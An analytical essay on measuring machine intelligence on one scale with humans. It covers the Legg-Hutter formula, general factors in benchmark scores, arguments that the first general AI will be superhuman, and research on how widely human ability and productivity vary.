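Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to put every possible agent on one scale, from a fly to a learning program, without using humans as the yardstick. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only places a person relative to other people. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

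$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent whose intelligence the formula measures.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
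- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row are very simple by this measure, because a short program can print them, while a long random string is complex.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total over all environments.

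Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 20 bits, and the 20-bit one was chess. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one millionth. A perfect chess program that earned nothing in the other two would score about 0.000001. A simple learning program that earned 0.6 and 0.4 in the easy environments and nothing at chess would score 0.0875, about 90,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

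The formula produces a single scale only because Legg and Hutter chose how to weight the environments. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their measure as one of a family, in which any set of non-negative weights defines a measure of intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to their choice of weights because environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

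The weights also depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure a program's length. Each extra bit halves a weight, so 20 extra bits shrink it about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of language matters little, because switching adds at most a fixed number of bits, and a small number if both languages are reasonable. In the example with three environments, though, a language with a two-bit command for chess would give chess a weight of 1/4. If it also made the other two descriptions 20 bits longer, the chess program would score far higher than the learner.

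Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much stronger result about how scores depend on the arbitrary choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed, gets the highest possible score on his original measure. Changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum, and can bring the score of any strategy that a computer could carry out as close as one likes to the maximum.

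Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which of the shorter candidates eventually finish running, and no general method can determine that. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time, but that would be another choice of weights.

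### Whether humans are general

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that human-level AI and AGI are different, though many people use the terms as synonyms because they take humans to be the model of general intelligence. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans don't meet this definition because machines already do things that no unaided person could learn, such as detecting from a picture of a retina whether someone smokes or working out a password from the sound of typing.

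Yampolskiy also cites a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random but fixed order. The signal contains the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

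Yampolskiy concludes that a true AGI could do everything people can and much more, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He adds that a sudden takeoff to superintelligence follows "from definitions". But it doesn't, because even if only a superintelligence counts as AGI, and AGI is therefore superhuman on arrival, the definition doesn't determine how many years will separate it from a machine that merely matches people.

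In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague use the idea that humans are specialists to argue for a different goal. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who is superb compared with other people but no good compared with programs that are no longer especially hard to write. They take this as a sign that humans in general are bad at chess. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, which feel easy to us but are hard for machines.

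In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In Goldfeder and colleagues' account of the argument, universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. General intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks human brains have that ability and are "in fact extremely general".

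Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain with unlimited time and memory could learn anything, real brains have little of either and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

The fraction is tiny. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are more than 10<sup>308</sup> different rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. But nearly all of these rules are patternless, and nobody would want to learn them. LeCun's side makes humans look narrow by counting all problems equally, while Hassabis makes them look general by considering problems somebody might care about and allowing unlimited resources. This is another disagreement about how much weight to give different problems. It matters less for human-level AI than either side's tone suggests, because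 a machine can match people whether or not people are general.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Learning speed is a sensible measure, especially for a company whose work keeps changing. But a system may learn chess quickly and laundry slowly, so its learning speeds also form a list, and ranking two systems still requires weights. The proposal leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, and "exceed humans" brings back the comparison with people that the proposal was meant to avoid.

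They also predict that specialized systems will outperform general ones, since a program that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at each task than a specialist. OpenAI's results for Astra are somewhat at odds with this prediction. One model set records in mathematics, software engineering and computer use, although most of its competitors in those tests were also general models.

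### Scores that rise and fall together

The best evidence for a single scale is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Statisticians can look for the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variance among test-takers. On ten unrelated tests, this total would capture only about a tenth of the variance. With human test-takers, it typically captures 40–60% (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists call what it measures the general factor, or *g*. The weights come from the data, which seems to answer the complaint that any choice of weights is arbitrary.

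AI models' scores correlate even more strongly. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results in a sample that included 591 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) the figure is almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. Krakauer's figure is the highest, at 90%, but it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

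Part of this agreement comes from progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that mixes the two will show strong correlations. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. A common factor remains, but the rule without weights can rank only half the pairs when five tests have a correlation of about 0.7.

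Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as companies build models that specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group has only four models, far too few to show a trend. After subtracting the general factor, he finds that the benchmarks tend to correlate negatively (−0.24 on average), which he takes as a sign of hidden specialization. However, subtracting an almost equally weighted total from five tests forces the correlations between the remainders to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations between particular pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Models that do better at school arithmetic than their overall level predicts tend to do worse than predicted on graduate-level science questions.

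Other studies have also found correlations between tests that a single general factor doesn't fully explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor, plus extra correlations between tests of similar content, such as two tests of mathematics. A 2023 analysis of 29 models instead found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but these were correlated with each other. So one number is a fairly good summary for ranking language models against each other.

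A factor that describes differences among models is much less useful for comparing models with people, because it may not describe how models and people differ. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic well and has no vocabulary. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which looks for such factors in AI models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

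Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and small groups of people the same three kinds of psychological test, and compared which versions were difficult for each. For eight of the models, the pattern of difficulty was either unlike the human one or the reverse of it, with the models doing relatively better where people struggled. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. People had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, but scored almost perfectly when given a record of their moves. Several models had the full record and still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version.

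This is good evidence for strange intelligence, but the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both among the strongest models tested, count against it. The same things were difficult for these models as for people, about as consistently as people agree with one another. The result is tentative because most of the tests had only 11 people. If it holds up, AI may be becoming less strange as it improves, which would make a single scale for people and machines more reasonable.

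Percentages on different tests have no common unit, because each depends on how hard the test's designers made the questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work that belongs to the software company Zapier, according to eChai Ventures. These scores don't show that Astra is less than half as good at office work as at mathematics. If Zapier dropped the tasks that the model fails most often, Astra's AutomationBench score would rise without any change in the model.

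The gap is also consistent with a general factor. Krakauer's method first rescales each test by how widely the models' scores vary on it, so what counts is a model's position among other models. Astra had the highest score in OpenAI's tables on both tests, and 41.4% was the first AutomationBench result above 40%. A more telling weakness is that, in a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, Astra at its highest effort setting still guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But we can't tell whether 41.4% or 51% is above or below human level until someone gives the same questions to people.

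## The view that general learning machines will be superhuman from the start

Russell predicts that by the time general-purpose AI exists, it will be far ahead of people in many areas. He gives two arguments for this. The first is that progress is uneven, so a machine that has just caught up with people at its worst subject will have passed them long before at its best subject. The second is that digital hardware gives a program more speed, memory and input bandwidth than a brain has. The arguments are easy to mistake for one because Russell makes them within a few sentences, but either could hold without the other.

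Uneven progress could give a machine superhuman abilities, and so could the advantages of being a computer program, but the two are separate. In an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Russell said that apes have better short-term memory than humans. If breeders improved apes one ability at a time until they matched people at everything, the resulting animal would have better short-term memory than ours without being a computer. A program whose abilities all improved in step would gain nothing from uneven progress, but its owners could still copy it.

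### Catching up at the worst subject

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, objects to the term "human-level" because it suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms. A human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic, for example. It would be at least as good as a human in every way, and so "what we would usually think of as extremely superhuman".

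The table illustrates this weakest-ability argument with invented scores for a machine on five abilities, in standard deviations above or below the median person.

| Ability | Now | Gain per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing long projects | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Reading diagrams | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Writing | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Programming | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +3 | +4.5 |
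| General knowledge | +2 | 2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |

In year 3 the machine reaches the median at managing long projects, so it matches or beats the median person at everything on the list. By then its other abilities are one, two, four and a half, and eight standard deviations above the median.

The size of each surplus depends on two things. Suppose the weakest ability starts at $s_w$ and gains $r_w$ a year, so that it reaches the median after $T = -s_w / r_w$ years. Another ability, which starts at $s_i$ and gains $r_i$ a year, will then stand at

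$$s_i + r_i T = (s_i - s_w) + (r_i - r_w)\,T.$$

The first bracket is the ability's head start over the weakest one, and the rest is how much that lead grows. General knowledge has a head start of 5 and gains an extra 1 a year for three years, so its surplus is 8. The surpluses of all the abilities add up to 15.5, of which 11 comes from head starts and 4.5 from faster growth.

If every ability started at −3 and gained 1 a year, both terms would be zero, and in year 3 the machine would be exactly at the median on everything. Grace's argument therefore depends on abilities being uneven, as today's AI's plainly are. It also assumes that developers don't do much to even them out. The machine in the table gains 6.5 standard deviations a year in total, and its three weak abilities are a combined 6 below the median. If its developers could move all their effort to those three, every ability would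 reach the median in about eleven months. The machine would then be ahead of the median person only in general knowledge, where 2% of people would still beat it. Developers can't move effort that freely, since a better method for reading diagrams, for example, may not exist yet, but companies have good reasons to work on the weaknesses that annoy their customers.

The argument also depends on a strict definition of human level. If human level means "median or better on most abilities", the machine reaches it in year 1, when it is still worse than about 98% of people at long projects. It qualifies after seven months if its average only has to reach the median.

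In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. He would test for it by first giving the system perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is already known, and a single failure would disqualify it. A team would then spend a month or two looking for any other typical mental task the system fails, and could even look inside the system. A system that passed would almost certainly be far better than people at something. Legg points out that current models already speak around 150 languages.

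Even under the strict definition, the machine in the example is not generally superhuman in year 3. If abilities follow a bell curve even at the extremes, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median, and only the machine's general knowledge exceeds that. Around 27,000 people would program better than it does, about 180 million would write better, and half of humanity would be better at managing long projects. At the same rates of progress, the machine would not beat the best human at long projects until year 9, more than six years after it reached human level. "Extremely superhuman" fairly describes its best ability, and perhaps its combination of abilities, but not everything it can do.

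### What a program gets from its computer

The argument from digital hardware doesn't depend on when each skill catches up. It can be set out as a chain of premises:

1. A general learning machine can learn nearly any mental task that people can learn.
2. It will be a program running on digital computers.
3. The owners of such a program can give it more computing power, feed it information quickly, store what it learns exactly, copy it, and let the copies share what they learn.
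4. These features help with nearly every mental task.
5. When the program first becomes general, its owners will have enough hardware to use them.

The conclusion is that the program will be far better than people in many respects as soon as it is general. The first premise is little more than a definition, and few people in the field dispute the second. Most of the literature supports the third with lists of what computers can do and brains can't.

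Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compiled one of the longer lists of digital minds' advantages, which also covers "uploads", human minds moved onto a computer. The list begins with faster hardware. A mind that thinks just 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month each year. A digital mind might also improve its own algorithms, design new parts for itself, or do without boredom. Copies with the same goals could cooperate without the selfishness that hampers large human groups, and one mind that mastered a skill might pass it to the rest. Sotala also lists human handicaps, such as the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

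The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital agents, five in hardware and five in software, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. One of the less obvious advantages is new mental modules. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier to us than geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A machine with similar machinery for engineering or business strategy would handle those subjects as easily as we recognize a face.

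Bostrom noted that machines can swap memories only if they share a format. He also thought that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers in 2014, although the best supercomputers were reaching plausible estimates of it.

Genewein and colleagues give a shorter list, of six advantages, because they include only those that grow as computers improve: input and output speed, internal processing speed, memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience. People benefit from faster computers too, but Genewein and colleagues think these six advantages will widen the gap between people and AI.

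The three lists overlap a good deal, but a program would not have all the listed advantages when it first became general.

| Advantage | Listed by | What a first general system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or more parallel thinking | All three | Enough affordable hardware |
| Fast input | Mainly Genewein and colleagues | Nothing more for digital text; sensors for the physical world |
| Large, exact memory | All three | A design that can make use of what it stores |
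| Copying | All three | Hardware for each copy |
| Sharing what copies learn | All three | Copies alike enough to exchange it |
| Shared goals | Sotala and Bostrom | Designers who build the goals in |
| New mental modules | Sotala and Bostrom | Further research |

A machine would have only some of these advantages simply by running on a computer. A program's owners can copy it on its first day, but they can't give it a new module for business strategy until somebody works out how to design one. This difference matters because the view is about what machines will be like *from the start*, and a list of possible advantages mostly shows how capable they could eventually become.

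Legg's comparison of a brain with a data centre has the same limitation. Legg says that a data centre can exceed the brain by a factor of a million or more in power, weight, signalling rate and signal speed. These figures are persuasive evidence for Legg's point that human intelligence is not the upper limit of what is possible. But we can't tell from them how much of the data centre the first general program will need to match a person.

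In 2018, Russell argued more directly that such machines would have an advantage from the start. He told Ford that as soon as machines can read, a machine can basically read all the books ever written, whereas no human can read more than a tiny fraction of them. An AGI that got past kindergarten reading level would therefore "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". On this argument, a modest reading ability would be enough, without a redesign or a later breakthrough.

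In 2022, language models could process thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, but Russell called their understanding of language brittle and often parrot-like. He could reply that these models had never really learned to read, since the machine he had in mind in 2018 could study a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems for the right reasons. Still, they show that a program can process far more text than a human and perform poorly. Later models are much better, but at least part of the improvement came from more capable programs, not just more text.

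Taking in so much information may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who compares how much a mind can process internally with how fast it can communicate. People think a great deal but speak and listen slowly, so they have to form deep models of the world and of one another, and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine with plenty of bandwidth may have less need to do this and might never learn how. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but are unsure whether this is enough.

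They also note that shared learning is limited because a record of what somebody else saw and did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose one copy of a medical program studies another's records and finds that patients who received a certain drug usually died. The drug may be dangerous, or the other copy may have given it only to the sickest patients without recording why. More records from extra copies don't remove this ambiguity.

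### Superhuman in many respects or in general

These arguments can lead to the weak conclusion that the first general machine will be superhuman in many respects, or to the strong conclusion that it will be superhuman in general, meaning better than the best humans at nearly all tasks. The argument from digital hardware reaches the strong conclusion only if we also assume that the machine's advantages will outweigh its remaining weaknesses at nearly every task.

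Most people who make these arguments hold only the weak conclusion. Genewein and colleagues write that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks", because current models already are, but they don't count such a machine as an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Russell's prediction in *If We Succeed* is about "many areas". In the 2018 interview, he expected machines to be far ahead along some dimensions and perhaps "fairly stunted" along others. He also told Ford that early AGI systems would be "very spiky", would still need people to supply much of their knowledge, and couldn't learn everything about how the world works by themselves.

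Legg moves further from the strong conclusion by putting a stage called "full AGI" between minimal AGI and superintelligence. A full AGI would be able to do everything that any human mind has done, such as inventing new theories in physics or writing great symphonies. In the interview with Google DeepMind, Legg warns that building a machine with typical human abilities doesn't mean we will know how to build one with extraordinary abilities. Legg adds that even a superintelligence might not be far ahead of people at everything, since some problems may be so hard to compute that no machine could do much better.

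In September 2026, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). He still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to a Chinese news report on the same interview (凤凰网, 2026, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*). If Legg is right that it is too early to declare AGI, the weak conclusion has come true early, because machines are already superhuman in many respects before they are general.

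Sotala lists many advantages digital minds could have but leaves open how far people could realize them. Faster thinking depends on better hardware, copying depends on having enough hardware, and nearly all the other advantages depend on digital minds being easy to modify. Sotala thought digital minds might stay "relatively weak for an extended time" until a breakthrough in hardware or software made them much more powerful.

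Arguments for the strong conclusion tend to rely on definitions. Yampolskiy's definition of AGI, for example, makes any AGI superhuman. The mathematician I. J. Good similarly defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) commentary on Sotala's paper points out that Good's argument already assumes a decisive advantage over people. The commentary argues that the case for such an advantage is reasonably strong, but that a list of advantages isn't enough to make the larger arguments persuasive, because the advantages must also be of the right kind.

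A third possibility is that the first general machine will not be superhuman in general but will become so soon afterwards. Alan Turing thought something like this. In a 1951 lecture that Russell quotes, he considered it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". People who say that AI will be superhuman from the start may often mean only this, but their claim then needs evidence about the rate of progress, not about what the first machine gains from running on a computer.

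### When strengths make up for weaknesses

A machine with many superhuman abilities can get close to superhuman performance in general, for example by using a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Suppose a person solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and a program solves it only 10% of the time. If the program can make 50 independent attempts while the person makes one, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. So a program that is much worse than a person at each attempt can still be much better at solving the problem. This works only if the program can tell which of its 50 answers is right, as it often can in programming or mathematics.

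Breadth could also make a machine superhuman. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a machine that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Nobody is an expert translator, geologist, surgeon and tax lawyer at once, so the machine might notice connections that a group of specialists would miss, even though it wouldn't beat the best of them in their own fields.

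Superhuman results could therefore come before every skill reaches the median. In year 2 of the example, the machine is still below average at managing long projects, but it programs better than almost anyone and its general knowledge is close to the best in the world. A company could have human managers divide up the projects and leave the pieces to the machine. The company's output might then be far beyond what its staff could produce alone, even though the machine would not yet be at human level by the strict definition.

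How far strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the task, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* has a formula that varies this. It combines scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ as

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average, in which a strong score fully offsets a weak one. Lower values of $p$ give weak scores more weight. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. GPT-5's score across the ten abilities in Hendrycks's definition is 58% when $p$ is 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at −0.5.

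GPT-5 does so badly at the lower values because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. In the paper's hypothetical example, a successor scores 30% for this and is otherwise identical. The ordinary average rises by only three points, but the geometric mean goes from 16% to about 55%. The size of the jump depends on the tiny number substituted for zero, but the effect is real if most work needs some of every ability. Filling the one gap that kept a machine from being general could also make its existing strengths far more useful. This is probably the best argument for expecting a general machine to be far ahead of people when it arrives.

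### What could hold the first ones back

One missing ability can block whole tasks until developers add it, however strong the machine's other abilities are. Suppose a job has five stages, and a machine succeeds at each of four stages 99% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. It completes the job on about 9.6% of attempts. Perfecting the four strong stages would raise that only to 10%.

Legg's example is learning on the job. Employers accept that new staff don't know everything but expect them to learn over time. In December 2025, Legg told Google DeepMind that AI systems were not very good at this, and that they were also shaky at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to solving either problem. Nine months later, according to Constantin, DeepMind's new institute also acknowledged that current systems still failed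 at some basic tasks but expected the gaps to close soon.

Copying doesn't help much with a missing ability, since every copy lacks it too. Running a program fifty times helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. People who trained in different places are less likely to share the same weakness. Sotala considers the objection that organizations such as companies and universities are already more powerful than any individual, so machines would only add more of the same. Sotala replies that organizations can work on more things at once by adding people, but can't make any of them think faster, and become less efficient as they grow. That is a good reason to expect groups of machines to overtake groups of people eventually, but copies that all lack an ability the job requires would still fail, however well they cooperated.

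Another problem is that a machine may need its speed and memory just to reach human level. Premise 4 treats them as additions to human ability. But suppose a program matches the median person only after reading thousands of times as much and making fifty attempts at each problem. Its score already reflects these advantages, so it would be a mistake to count them again and conclude that the program is superhuman. Since these advantages grow with hardware, its owners might still improve it with more computing power, but they would have to buy that power first.

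For this reason, we may learn little about a machine's effects from its first appearance. Grace points out that a machine that reaches human level at any cost could plausibly arrive years before one that does so at human cost, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. If a general program needed a whole data centre to do one translator's work, its owners could copy it in principle but might not be able to afford a second copy.

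Hardware could instead improve faster than software, in which case the computers that a general program needs may be available long before anyone knows how to write it. Its owners would then have far more computing power than they needed to run it, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang. In 2012, estimates of the computing power needed for a digital mind ranged from 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second for an efficient AI to 10<sup>25</sup> for a detailed copy of a brain, so the same computer might have been able to run millions of minds or been too slow to run one.

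If the first general machine is expensive, its cost may fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that cost a thousand times as much as a human worker would match the worker's price in about five years. Average prices for reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science have recently fallen thirteenfold a year, which would shorten the wait to less than three years. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that more advanced AI may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the savings. Until the cost falls, a drug company might pay for one copy to work on a valuable problem, but the machine would be too expensive for routine work such as translating a contract.

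## How widely people differ in ability

The range of human ability looks narrow in some studies and very wide in others. In one large collection of physical and mental measurements, people near the top of a group of a thousand typically do two or three times as well as people near the bottom. In a count of scientific papers, some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others. If the range is wide, a steadily improving machine will spend longer at roughly human level, so it matters which finding is more accurate and whether the two conflict at all.

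The low figures come from David Wechsler, a psychologist who later designed some of the best-known IQ tests. For his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*, he examined about ninety studies of some 200 to nearly 100,000 people each. He measured each range by ranking every thousand people from lowest to highest and dividing the 999th person's result by the second's, which left out the highest and lowest. William Stephenson's review of the book gives some of the ratios.

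| Trait | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they tend to think. Stephenson partly agreed, but noticed that the ratios between high and low scores rose with the complexity of the ability, and he knew of data with larger ratios. On an intelligence test that about 400 students took each year at University College London, scores ran from 50 near the bottom to 400 near the top, a ratio of eight. Stephenson thought the ratio could reach the hundreds if the people tested were varied enough. He was right, because the ratio grows without limit as the lower score approaches zero.

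William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, reported the fiftyfold gap between scientists in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Zener (1968) described a similar count in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, so the ratio between the most and least productive is undefined.

Ordinary jobs show smaller differences. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) measured the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of the average. In non-sales jobs, it was about 19% for low-complexity work, 32% for medium-complexity work and 48% for the most complex work. So a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below average in the simplest jobs, and 2.8 times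 as much in the most complex. Differences in sales jobs were considerably larger.

### A famous ratio

The most notorious figure comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal or by handing in their programs and waiting two hours for the results. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. They debugged one at the terminal and the other by handing it in.

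The programmers worked faster at the terminal, but the differences between individuals were more striking. The slowest person needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. They differed much less on some other measures. For example, the longest algebra program was about six times as long as the shortest.

The 28:1 ratio compares two people who worked under different conditions. In a passage quoted in *Communications of the ACM*, Dickey pointed out that the slow one worked in machine language and had to wait for results, while the fast one used a higher-level language at a terminal. Dickey also noted in *Programmer Variability* that only eight of the twelve were familiar with the higher-level language.

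Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, recalculated the ratio from the original data. Separating the two working conditions reduces it to 14:1, and leaving out the people who avoided the higher-level language reduces it to 9.5:1. Prechelt also objected to comparing the fastest person with the slowest, because that ratio grows with the size of the group. He preferred to split a group into a faster and a slower half and compare the middle person of each. By this measure, the ratio for debugging the algebra program is at most 3.3:1.

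Prechelt collected times for 614 people on 61 software tasks. The typical person in the slower half took about twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. He warned that the times don't capture everything, since people in most of the experiments could finish sooner by doing worse work.

Even when the slower half of a group typically takes only twice as long as the faster half, the slowest person can take many times as long as the fastest. If people's times also follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, the slowest person would typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, 13 times as long in a group of 100, and 28 times as long in a group of 1,000. The width of the human range therefore depends on how many people are included.

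*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives a similar example of Java programmers. The slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the 75th percentile of times was only 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the 50th. The article concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But programmers at the 90th percentile of times are slow, so the 3.7 measures how far slow programmers fall behind average ones, not how far good ones are ahead.

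*The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) attributes only about half of the variation in programming effort to differences between people, and the rest to the same person doing better or worse from day to day. If the same split held for Prechelt's tasks, and times were log-normal, the twofold gap between halves would shrink to a factor of about 1.6 once each person had done enough tasks for good and bad days to cancel out.

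### Star performers

Most of these experiments timed people on tasks that took a few hours. Over a career, a few people may achieve far more than everyone else. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, 633,263 people in total. They tested whether each sample was closer to a bell curve or to a power law, in which extreme results are much more common.

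Of 25,006 researchers in agriculture, 460 published ten or more papers in the field's top five journals in nine and a half years, while a bell curve predicts about 35. Of the 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, 64 had more than ten nominations, while a bell curve predicts five. The pattern held in 186 of the 198 groups, according to a report carried by the Florida public broadcaster WFSU (2014).

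It is easy to fit such data better than a bell curve does. The researchers in agriculture averaged 1.91 papers with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve with those values would put about 23% of them below zero papers. The sample also excluded anyone who had published nothing in those journals, which removes the bottom of the range.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that O'Boyle and Aguinis's extreme results may have come from the way they measured performance. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to judge the shape of the distribution, such as including the full range of performers, covering a fixed period and comparing people in similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they showed that measures could produce very lopsided distributions when they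 broke one or more of these conditions, and fitted a bell curve better when they came closer to meeting them.

O'Boyle and Aguinis counted 173 members of the US House of Representatives who had served more than 13 terms, while a bell curve predicts no more than 13 such members. But a politician can serve that long because of great skill or a safe seat, so the count is not a clear measure of differences in ability.

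Aguinis later revised the claim about power laws. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven curves fit 229 samples of people's output. A curve with an exponential tail, which has fewer extreme performers than a pure power law, was probably the best fit in 75% of the samples. The difference can be large. In a power law that they use as an illustration, the top tenth of people produce 99.5% of the total output. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) also warns that power laws are hard to distinguish statistically from log-normal distributions.

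So output is often lopsided, especially when researchers count papers, awards or sales, but nobody has shown that ability is equally lopsided.

### Skills in the whole population

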